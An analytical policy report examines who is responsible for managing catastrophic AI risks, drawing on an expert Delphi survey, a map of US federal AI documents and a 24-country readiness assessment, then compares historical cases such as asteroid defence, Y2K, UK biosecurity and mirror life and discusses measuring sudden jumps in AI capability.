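A research agenda can include the right questions about an AI risk even when nobody manages that risk. Three studies from 2026 help show who, if anyone, is managing AI risks. One surveyed experts on how likely various risks are and who should deal with them, another counted how often US federal documents cover each risk, and the third looked for evidence that 24 countries were ready to respond.

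### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri of the research group MIT FutureTech and his colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk to qualify. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

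The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to environmental harm. The list came from an MIT project that had sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that both would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

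| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design, AI development and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system acting against human goals. This is the survey entry closest to a sudden jump in AI capability, although no question covered how quickly the abilities might arrive.

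On the UK's risk register, a chance of either 12% or 21.5% over five years would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood, the same as disease X. If the experts are right, a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities is too likely to count as a tail risk.

The percentages can't be added together. One event, such as an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped design, could belong under several headings, and one catastrophe might make another more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind.

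### A low bar for catastrophe

The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. At the value of $5 million per life used earlier, a million deaths equal a loss of $5 trillion, which is 50 times the financial threshold. The experts gave one probability for the whole category, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death and how much to very expensive damage. A pilot used a financial threshold of $10 billion, which the team raised because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

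Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of precisely defined events, have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030. The experts' 21.5% is at least 60 times as high, but it includes catastrophes that kill as few as 1 million people. Both estimates could be right. For example, if one in 100 of the experts' catastrophes killed 800 million people, the chance of one that large would be about 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range.

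Differences between the participants probably explain some of the gap too. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about its risks. Of the 826 people the team invited through channels it could track, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Experts rated their own specialisms, which they may find especially alarming. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, more than the 12.5% expected by chance but still a minority.

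The averages also hide sharp disagreement within the panel about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. For example, if three-quarters of a hypothetical panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the rest put it at 71%, the average would be 21.5%, which no panelist believed. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average. It does not mean that the true chance of catastrophe is probably in that range.

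Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would call even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That depends on what a framework measures. Suppose a disaster with a 21.5% five-year chance would kill exactly one million of the world's eight billion people. The yearly chance is about 4.7%, so an average person's yearly risk of dying in it is

0.047 × 1 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 170,000.

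That is well below the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable, so a limit on each person's risk would allow this disaster. Only a rule about how many people might die at once would forbid it.

The fall from 21.5% to 12% is useful even if both figures are too high. If each catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the precautions would save an expected $9.5 billion over five years. If the experts had overestimated both chances tenfold, the saving would still be $950 million. That could justify a substantial programme, but the survey results don't show which one. The experts were given only a one-sentence description of the precautions, so they probably imagined different policies, and they were not asked which measures would work.

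### Who should act and who would suffer

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. So did "governance actors", a group that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. AI users and the wider public were rated the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's responsibility rating was mostly 2 or 3. Developers were rated moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

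In dangerous industries, it is normal for one group to be at risk and another to be responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers would die in a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability in aviation give those responsible strong reasons to protect everyone else. Saeri and colleagues consider the AI equivalents new or absent.

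The survey defined responsibility by an actor's obligation (how far it should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Obligation and capability are close to duty and resources, two parts of risk ownership. But causal influence is different from authority, because a company that creates a danger has a great deal of causal influence over it but may have no power over competitors that create the same danger.

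Experts gave a single rating for all three parts together, so a 5 for developers might mean that they can fix the problem or only that they cause it. A 5 for governance actors is even harder to use because it could refer to a ministry with legal powers, a regulator without enough staff, or a standards body that can't order anyone to do anything. In Britain, it would not settle which department should write the plan for an AI emergency. The ratings show who experts think should be responsible for AI risks, not who is. A follow-up survey could ask about the three parts separately and name actual organisations.

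Better evidence might not settle the remaining disagreements. It can help establish who is exposed to a risk, but whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers build is largely a question of values. Experts disagreed most about such middle cases. In the survey, they also gave high ratings to two groups at once. Saeri and colleagues think this could provide several layers of protection or create an "accountability sink", in which everyone shares responsibility and nobody exercises it.

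### Why developers may hold back

Developers have the most direct control over their models, but competition gives them a reason not to use that control. A company that delays a release to make it safer loses customers and revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Several experts in the survey mentioned the race between developers and the advantage of being first.

Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in profit and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is

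0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

or twice the cost. But a company worth $300 billion can't lose more than $300 billion, whatever a court orders it to pay. The most it can expect to save by waiting is

0.001 × $300 billion = $300 million.

Waiting would leave the company $200 million worse off even if it were legally liable for all the damage. If a competitor released a similar model during the delay, society would benefit less from the wait, and the delay might not be worth its cost to anyone.

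Liability therefore works less well for tail risks than for ordinary harms, which a large company can afford to pay for. A safety requirement that applies to every developer before release does not depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards, and no company falls behind by obeying it. Saeri and colleagues list regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency rules as ways to change the incentives. They also warn that competitive pressure may lead developers to lobby for weaker rules, so that the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together.

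The argument is sound in theory, but the survey did not measure how companies behave. Developers also have some reason to be cautious, because a serious accident could expose them to lawsuits and new regulation long before it bankrupted anyone. That reason is strongest for accidents likely to happen while the current managers are in charge.

### A map of US federal documents

A coverage map is a table showing which risks a set of laws, policies or institutions addresses, and in how much detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents one based on 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents, all last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The map uses the same 24 risks as the Delphi study, and several people worked on both.

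In an earlier stage of the MIT project, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered each risk and each of 14 economic sectors. A score of 1 meant no coverage, 2 meant a brief mention, and 3 meant a detailed description of measures, usually at least a paragraph for a risk. Hung and colleagues use these scores to calculate breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that cover it in detail. For example, 160 of the 684 documents mention fraud, and 62 of those cover it in detail, so its breadth is 23% and its depth is 39%.

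They then compare how exposed each sector is to a risk, according to the Delphi experts, with how often documents on that risk mention the sector. For one sector and one risk, the divergence is

(v − 1) ÷ 4 − s,

where v is the experts' vulnerability rating from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

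Experts gave finance a 5 for its exposure to fraud, which becomes 1 on the new scale. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is

1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

A sector rated 3 that appeared in 60% of the documents would have a divergence of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10, meaning it received slightly more attention than expected from its rating.

Hung and colleagues intend the divergences only for ranking sectors. The 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the necessary regulation is missing, because it would be zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, including those about fraud in benefits or education. Most divergences are positive for the same reason.

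Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Squaring gives extra weight to large divergences. With only two risks, divergences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.50, but 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.64. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets far too much attention for one risk looks the same as one that gets far too little.

Another version of the score takes depth into account. It replaces s with

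√(s × (0.1 + 0.9d)),

where d is the share of documents mentioning both the sector and the risk that cover them in detail. If documents on fraud in finance are as detailed as documents on fraud in general, d is 0.39 and the divergence falls from 0.80 to about 0.70. Adding depth can therefore make a gap look smaller, even when fewer than half of the documents are detailed. Finance and health care had the largest overall gaps on this version, and finance had the largest when the score used breadth alone.

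### Rare and severe risks on the map

The sector scores say little about tail risks, which could affect every sector at once. The counts for each risk are more useful.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
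| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 |

The documents cover dangerous capabilities fairly well for this collection, giving details in about a third of the mentions. They give much less coverage to AI systems that pursue their own goals, the entry closest to loss of control. Multi-agent risks arise when many AI systems interact and, for example, collude or spread one another's failures. These risks get almost no coverage, although the Delphi experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to them. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents give more detail on risks that fit existing regulatory categories, such as privacy, than on problems that are new, technical and hard to attribute to anyone.

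Of the 251 documents that mention the dangers of competition, only 16% describe detailed measures. Federal officials and lawmakers have evidently noticed that competition might lead to unsafe releases, but they have written much less about how to prevent them.

The list has no separate row for a sudden jump in AI capability because it sorts risks by the kind of danger rather than by how quickly it arrives. A bill requiring companies to report an unexpected leap in a model's abilities would probably count under dangerous capabilities, and a reader of the map could not tell it apart from a bill written for steady progress. The map can reveal gaps only in the coverage of the 24 risks it lists.

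### From thin coverage to a missing owner

These counts don't show that nobody is responsible for the risks at the bottom of the table. Finance has the largest gap on the map, but it is also one of the most heavily regulated parts of the economy. The archive behind the map leaves out most general laws that don't deal specifically with AI, so a bank regulator's ordinary powers over fraud don't appear. General laws probably fill less of the gap for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because no earlier technology gave lawmakers quite the same problem to address.

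Heavy coverage doesn't prove that anyone is responsible for a risk either. The 684 documents include bills that never became law, and a failed bill counts as much as a major executive order. A document can also discuss a risk without giving anyone power over it. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for a plan to deal with security weaknesses but set no criteria for judging it, and others that call for departments to coordinate without specifying what each should do. A single law that gave an agency the duty, powers and money to manage a risk would do more to establish responsibility for it than many documents like these.

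The smallest counts may also be wrong. If the AI model wrongly found multi-agent risks in just 1% of the documents that don't mention them, about seven of the nine results would be false. It could also have missed some real mentions. The MIT project compared AI models with expert reviewers on only six documents before choosing one, and Hung and colleagues call for more extensive checks. An appendix to their paper swaps the descriptions of fraud and weapons. This may be only a printing error, but if the AI model received the swapped descriptions, the counts for these two risks should be switched, and the 20% for finance would be unreliable too.

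The map also ends on 20 January 2026. Some laws in the collection took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days, so bills from 2025 could have become law after the cut-off. The map leaves out state laws, private standards and classified documents.

A better test would be for a lawyer to read the few detailed documents, ten on AI pursuing its own goals and one on multi-agent risks. The lawyer could check whether each is in force, which organisation it names, and whether that organisation has the power to compel developers to act and the money for the work. This would probably take a few days. If none of the documents passed, the lawyer would still have to check general law, but the list of organisations that might be responsible would be much shorter. Without such a check, thin coverage is a good reason to look for a responsible organisation but only weak evidence that there isn't one.

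### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks for evidence of what governments have done as well as what they have written. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing. They graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Each indicator had five possible grades, and the top two meant "relatively stable arrangements".

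Several indicators correspond roughly to parts of risk ownership.

| Indicator | Closest to | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that divide responsibility for AI | Duty | About 6 of 24 |
| Control over the deployment of AI systems | Authority | 5 of 24 |
| Government bodies, internal rules and resources | Resources | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring of AI risks | Spotting a risk | 16 of 24 |
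| Reporting of AI incidents | Learning from a failure | 6 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | Acting together | 7 of 24 |

At most five countries can have stable arrangements for all three of duty, authority and resources, because only five have them for authority. There may be no country with all three, because the first three figures add up to about 18 and the groups need not overlap. Three times as many countries have stable arrangements for monitoring risks as for controlling deployment. The OECD found a similar weakness in Ireland, Israel and Korea, which were better at identifying risks than at managing them.

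The grades correspond only loosely to risk ownership. A country can get a top grade on resources without a dedicated budget if it has, among other things, a permanent body and a training programme for civil servants. For a top grade on duty, laws must set out the obligations of at least four groups, such as developers, users and regulators, and officials must have acted under those laws since 2024. This standard is demanding for AI laws in general, but it does not test whether anyone is responsible for the most severe risks.

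The emphasis on past action works less well for tail risks than for common problems, where a rule that nobody enforces may be worthless. A country gets a top grade for control over deployment only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator blocked a chatbot over a privacy breach could therefore outrank one with stronger emergency powers that it has never needed. Exercises would be a fairer test of unused powers. They count towards the grade for responding to AI incidents, for which about 40% of the countries had stable arrangements.

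The World Internet Conference picks out five indicators as relevant to catastrophic risks: safety research, adversarial testing, control over deployment, independent verification, and cross-border warnings and exercises. Safety research is the strongest, with stable arrangements in 11 of the 24 countries. The five don't include laws that divide responsibility, so a government could do well on all of them and still have no one in charge when a test reveals a dangerous model.

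The assessment shares some of the US map's limits. It counts only rules and actions that deal specifically with AI, and it leaves out military uses, although defence ministries are among the few bodies that routinely plan for extreme events. "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The countries are not a random sample, and some results for France, Germany and Italy are linked because a single EU law counts for all three.

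The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls a model, who has information about it, and who can respond. The Delphi experts also think developers should do much of the work. This is sensible for everyday duties, because a developer can change or shut down its own service faster than any government could. But a developer can't order a competitor to do the same, or withdraw copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

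## How earlier risks acquired an owner

Risks that nobody owns sometimes get an owner. Asteroid impacts, the year 2000 computer problem, biological threats to the UK and mirror life went for years with nobody in overall charge. Governments have since given someone at least part of the duty, authority and resources to manage each risk, although mirror life still has no full owner.

### Asteroid impacts

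Asteroid impacts became a serious scientific subject in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that one had killed off the dinosaurs. In July 1994, astronomers watched the pieces of a broken comet hit Jupiter. In 1998, Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200 of these, some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025).

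NASA had until 2008 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide, and the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) records that it was close to that goal by 2009. In 2005, Congress passed a law that set a harder goal, requiring NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, by 2020. The law also made warning of impacts one of the agency's official purposes.

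NASA now had a clear duty but hardly any organisation to carry it out. In 2014 its inspector general, who audits the agency, found that one executive managed a fragmented, loosely structured set of research activities. NASA had no official procedure for telling the rest of the government about a possible impact. Officials used the audit to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, 36 years after the Alvarez paper.

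The new office pays for telescope searches, coordinates with other agencies and starts the official notifications when an asteroid looks dangerous. Its observation programme had $41 million for 2025. But a later audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025), found that one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, still oversaw the office. Most of its other staff worked part-time. Funding constraints had also delayed NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search, from 2026 to 2028 and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

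Progress on this risk is unusually easy to count. NASA lists 874 asteroids wider than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain, so the search for the largest ones is about 95% complete. For those wider than 140 metres, it has found 11,373 and expects another 14,000:

11,373 ÷ (11,373 + 14,000) ≈ 45%.

The share rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, although NASA's planetary defence officer put it at about 40% in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). On either figure, NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. At the 2014–2025 rate of about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s. If NEO Surveyor launches in 2028 and meets its goal of 90% within 12 years, NASA would reach it by about 2040.

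The warning procedure was used in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which NASA's monitoring system had found might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability had passed 1%, the level at which NASA must alert the White House, Congress and other agencies if the object is more than 10 metres wide. NASA also notified the United Nations through an international warning network that it coordinates. By February, further observations had reduced the estimated chance of an impact to almost zero.

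This was a false alarm only in a loose sense, because if NASA's probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 alerts issued at exactly 1% should end without an impact. Officials had agreed on the threshold in advance, so nobody had to decide during the scare whether a 1% risk was worth mentioning. They might not have been able to stop an asteroid that was on course to hit. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times reports that there is currently no way to deflect a dangerous one.

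### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. For most of the next 25 years, managers could reasonably expect to replace their software before the problem mattered. Many systems exchanged data, so one organisation's faulty dates could cause errors in another's records, but nobody was responsible for these systems as a whole.

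That changed as the date approached. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. Britain had set up a similar body, Action 2000, the year before. Don Cruickshank, a former telecommunications regulator, led its work with businesses and essential services, and the cabinet minister Margaret Beckett chaired the ministerial committee that supervised the government's preparations.

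Koskinen had the president's backing but little direct power. Each federal agency had to repair its own systems, and he couldn't give orders to private companies. Congress helped in October 1998 by limiting companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, which made it safer for them to share what they had found. It also provided about $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Federal agencies eventually spent roughly $8.5 billion of the estimated $100 billion spent across the United States. In Britain, Action 2000 had no new power to compel providers of essential services, but it put pressure on the slow ones by publishing colour-coded assessments of how ready each service was.

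Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, but the millennium bug was real. Software at a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women that year, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

People still dispute whether the world needed to spend so much. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, pointed out that there were few serious problems in countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. Quiggin thought that many organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. Defenders of the programme reply that the countries that started late relied less on old software and could use corrections that suppliers had already developed for customers elsewhere.

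The sceptics' comparison is good evidence against checking every minor system. It is much weaker evidence against the early repairs to banks, telephone networks and power companies, because a country that bought corrected software benefited from other people's spending. Researchers could separate the necessary repairs from the unnecessary checks only if they knew what each system would have done without repair, and hardly anyone had a reason to find out once the work was finished.

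The fixed date removed a common obstacle to prevention. A politician dealing with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk will probably leave office before anything happens, but Clinton knew that this deadline fell within his term. Koskinen's council could also close in 2000 because its task had ended, whereas an owner for most other tail risks would have to justify its budget indefinitely.

### UK biological security

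Britain's first public national risk register, published in 2008, included a pandemic, and the health department led the planning for one. Other departments dealt with animal disease, laboratory safety and terrorism. The government published a biological security strategy in 2018, but no minister was specifically responsible for the whole subject. The Covid-19 pandemic made the weaknesses in these arrangements hard to ignore.

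In a strategy published in June 2023, 15 years after the first register, the UK government promised a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament. It also promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council to work with businesses and other organisations. According to a government statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2024), by October 2024 it had a lead minister, a dedicated Cabinet Office team, the council and a "senior responsible owner", the civil service term for the official who answers for delivering a programme.

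Departments kept control of the money. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*, funding for specific biological risks still follows the lead department model, in which each department sets priorities within its own budget. The minister can therefore press a department to spend more on disease surveillance but may have to persuade it to give up something else.

Delivery started slowly. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* criticised the pace of the first year, and the first full implementation report did not appear until mid-2025. The next one, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), came out in July 2026 and describes much more activity:

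- Fourteen departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, a shared system for tracking outbreaks, which officials relied on during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.
- Thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history.
- The government announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres and about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness.

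Most of these measure activity, and the government was assessing its own work. They show that the strategy has produced equipment and practice, but not how much it has reduced the risk. One of the clearer tests is a service that identifies respiratory infections from their genetic material. The government planned to expand it from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and reached 18 sites. Patients there waited an average of seven hours for a diagnosis, compared with two or three days for standard tests.

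Preventing dangerous work by private companies remains harder. Companies that make DNA to order can follow official guidance on screening customers' requests, but ministers were still deciding whether to make it law. They planned only to "scope options" for wider legislation.

The arrangements may also change with the government. Darren Jones, one of the most senior ministers in the Cabinet Office, signed the foreword to the July report, but Keir Starmer's government left office later in the year. The July report puts the science department in charge of responsible innovation, the part of the strategy that covers mirror biology, but the government decided that month to divide up the department. A new minister can take over quickly if the post and its staff survive, but otherwise departments could easily return to managing their separate parts of the problem.

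### Mirror life

Scientists could have found an owner for the risk from mirror life much earlier. A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that such life would have built-in immunity to attack by normal life (Smith, 2025, *Mirror Image Biology*). A 2010 article in *Wired* raised the same concern. Neither led to a lasting organised response. Around 2018, two leading synthetic biologists, Kate Adamala and John Glass, began working towards a mirror cell.

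By December 2024 both had changed their minds. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for a ban. Their technical report had involved specialists in immunity, evolution and ecology as well as people who build synthetic cells. According to a summary by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the report recommended that funders commit not to support mirror-life research and that scientists pause their work in the area.

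In the 1970s, pioneers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, helped to arrange a moratorium on their research. The Mint article compares that moratorium with the halt on mirror life. Recombinant DNA research was able to resume under safety rules, but the halt on mirror life has no planned end.

Research funders responded first. Several in the United States have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

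The strongest government action is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It has a weak effect on privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life-science money must look for prohibited types of research supported by other funders and report them every year, so a university that hid such work would break the rule. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though refusing could affect its chances of getting federal money later. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance.

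Other bodies have mainly produced advice:

| Body | What it had done by late 2026 | Power to stop an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academies | Held a workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings | None |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for early international guardrails | None |
| Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation | Convened a group to draft recommendations for governments | None |
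| US and Chinese non-governmental organisations | Stated jointly that nobody should ever create mirror organisms | None |
| UK government | Promised to work with experts on the risks | Existing laws only |

The National Academies do not issue recommendations from workshops, so their workshop could record the disagreements but not settle them. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for guardrails well before anyone could create such an organism, but the board cannot impose them. The joint statement came from the US-based NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, as reported in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups describe their own work. The statement matters because the two countries are scientific competitors, although it binds neither government.

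Much of this activity depends on one charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. It asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. It also supplies the secretariat for the working group that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened, and it helped organise a summit in Singapore in September 2026, as Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* notes. The fund is the closest thing to an international coordinator for mirror life. It has staff and a purpose, but it has no authority over laboratories, and its donors could stop funding it.

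Nobody has made a mirror organism since the warning, but that is very weak evidence that the halt works. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported estimates that mirror life was more than ten years away and would need a large investment, so probably nobody would have made one by 2026 even if scientists had ignored the warning. For now, a better measure would be how many funders refuse such work and how many laboratories still say they want to do it.

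Huxiu reports that scientists also disagree about whether a ban is right at this stage. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that waiting is dangerous because there may be few reliable signs that someone is close to creating it. It recommends that the United States approach China first, promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so, and start work on laws and treaties in parallel because both take years.

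### Conditions that recur

The four histories have fewer things in common than one might expect.

| | Asteroids | Year 2000 problem | UK biological security | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1980 | 1971 | 2008 | 1992 |
| Dedicated public body or minister | 2016 | 1998 in the US | 2023 | None |
| Event that drew attention | Comet hitting Jupiter | None | Covid-19 | None |
| Fixed deadline | For the survey only | Yes | No | No |
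| Measure of progress | Share of asteroids found | Systems repaired | Mostly activities | None agreed |

The starting dates are debatable. Concern about British biosecurity, for example, could be dated from well before 2008. By the dates used here, dedicated bodies took 15 to 36 years to appear, and mirror life has already gone 34 years without one.

In every case, specialists could explain how the harm would happen, and other people could check the explanation. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, and a programmer can set a computer's clock forward to see what fails. A shock helped in two cases but wasn't essential, since a deadline or a persuasive technical report could also prompt action. For each risk, an existing institution also had relevant staff or authority. NASA already had astronomers, the White House could direct federal agencies, and research funders already decided which biology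 projects to pay for.

Few groups strongly opposed efforts to reduce these risks. No industry makes money from leaving asteroids undiscovered, and 6 in 10 Americans consider monitoring them a top priority for NASA. Businesses complained about the cost of year 2000 repairs, but a bank that fixed its computers protected itself. The few laboratories interested in mirror cells had no large commercial market to defend.

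AI differs most on this point. At least three of the five conditions that Mint identified behind the mirror-life halt are clearly missing. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, the research community is far too large for a few pioneers to stop, and governments treat leadership in AI as a national advantage. Agreement about the danger is also much weaker. A sudden jump in capability has no fixed date, and there is no agreed measure, like the share of asteroids found, of how much work remains.

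A government could build on AISI's specialists, who already test advanced models, or on the public warnings many AI researchers have given about their own field. But the abilities of AI models can change substantially within months, so a delay like the 36 years before NASA created its asteroid office would probably leave the new owner with a different problem from the one that prompted its creation. The asteroid population hardly changed in those years, so that delay did not make the danger worse.

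### Why four cases prove little

These cases are known partly because somebody eventually acted, which makes it risky to treat their common features as causes. Suppose there are 100 neglected risks, and a frightening event has drawn attention to 75 of them. Eight get an owner, six with such an event and two without. Anyone who studied only those eight would find a frightening event in three-quarters of them and might conclude that it helped. Yet the success rate is the same in both groups:

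6 ÷ 75 = 2 ÷ 25 = 8%.

A small number of cases also makes coincidences likely. Imagine ten features that have nothing to do with getting an owner, each present independently in half of all risks. The chance that any one of them appears in all four cases is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 48%.

The conditions that seem to have helped with asteroids were not enough for very large volcanic eruptions. Researchers have a good record of how often these eruptions happen, no industry profits from neglecting them, and the 2022 Tonga eruption was a vivid warning. Many countries also have agencies that monitor volcanoes. Yet Cassidy and Mani found no coordinated action to prepare for a very large eruption. Perhaps the difference was that Congress gave NASA a target it could count, but two cases are too few to establish that.

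These cases still show that governments can set up a warning system for an event that may not happen for centuries, and that scientists can abandon a line of research before it hurts anyone. To learn what makes such outcomes more likely, researchers could list dangers that scientists had described by, say, 1990, and trace what happened to all of them, including those that nobody took responsibility for.

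## Sudden jumps in AI capability: definition, evidence and warning

A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same period. Detecting a jump requires choosing a measure, a trend and a period, and each choice can affect whether an increase counts as one. For most of 2026, the broadest measure of AI capability rose steadily while some narrower ones rose sharply.

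### Measuring a jump against the trend

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single scale. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. A simple way to look for a jump is to divide the actual gain by the gain that the trend predicted:

gain ÷ (14 × days ÷ 365).

A ratio near 1 means progress is on trend. The best score was about 162 in April 2026 and 167 in September, 133 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trend predicted a gain of 5.1 points and the actual gain was 5, a ratio of 0.98, so Astra was not a jump on this measure.

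The next record came sooner, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about 67 days after Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 174, compared with 169 for Astra on an updated version of the index. This 5-point gain is about 1.9 times the 2.6 points expected from the trend over that time. But if the period starts in April, the two gains add up to 10 points in 200 days, which is only 1.3 times the trend.

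The scores also change. Lee gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below its later score. That difference is larger than the 2.4 points by which Fable 5.2 beat the trend. Epoch has since adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to estimate uncertainty better. The new method moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, so it probably doesn't explain the whole change. Bogaart and colleagues call the new record notable but "just one data point", which seems right.

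Progress can also get far ahead of the trend without any single large step. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the index would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 14 points above it after a year. Someone who compared each new model only with the previous one might never notice a jump, but safeguards planned for the following year would already be late.

### A jump in one skill

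An average can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Suppose an index averages 20 skills. If 19 of them rise by one point and the other rises by 21, the average rises by two points, which looks like one or two months of ordinary progress. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also compresses many skills into one number. Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress.

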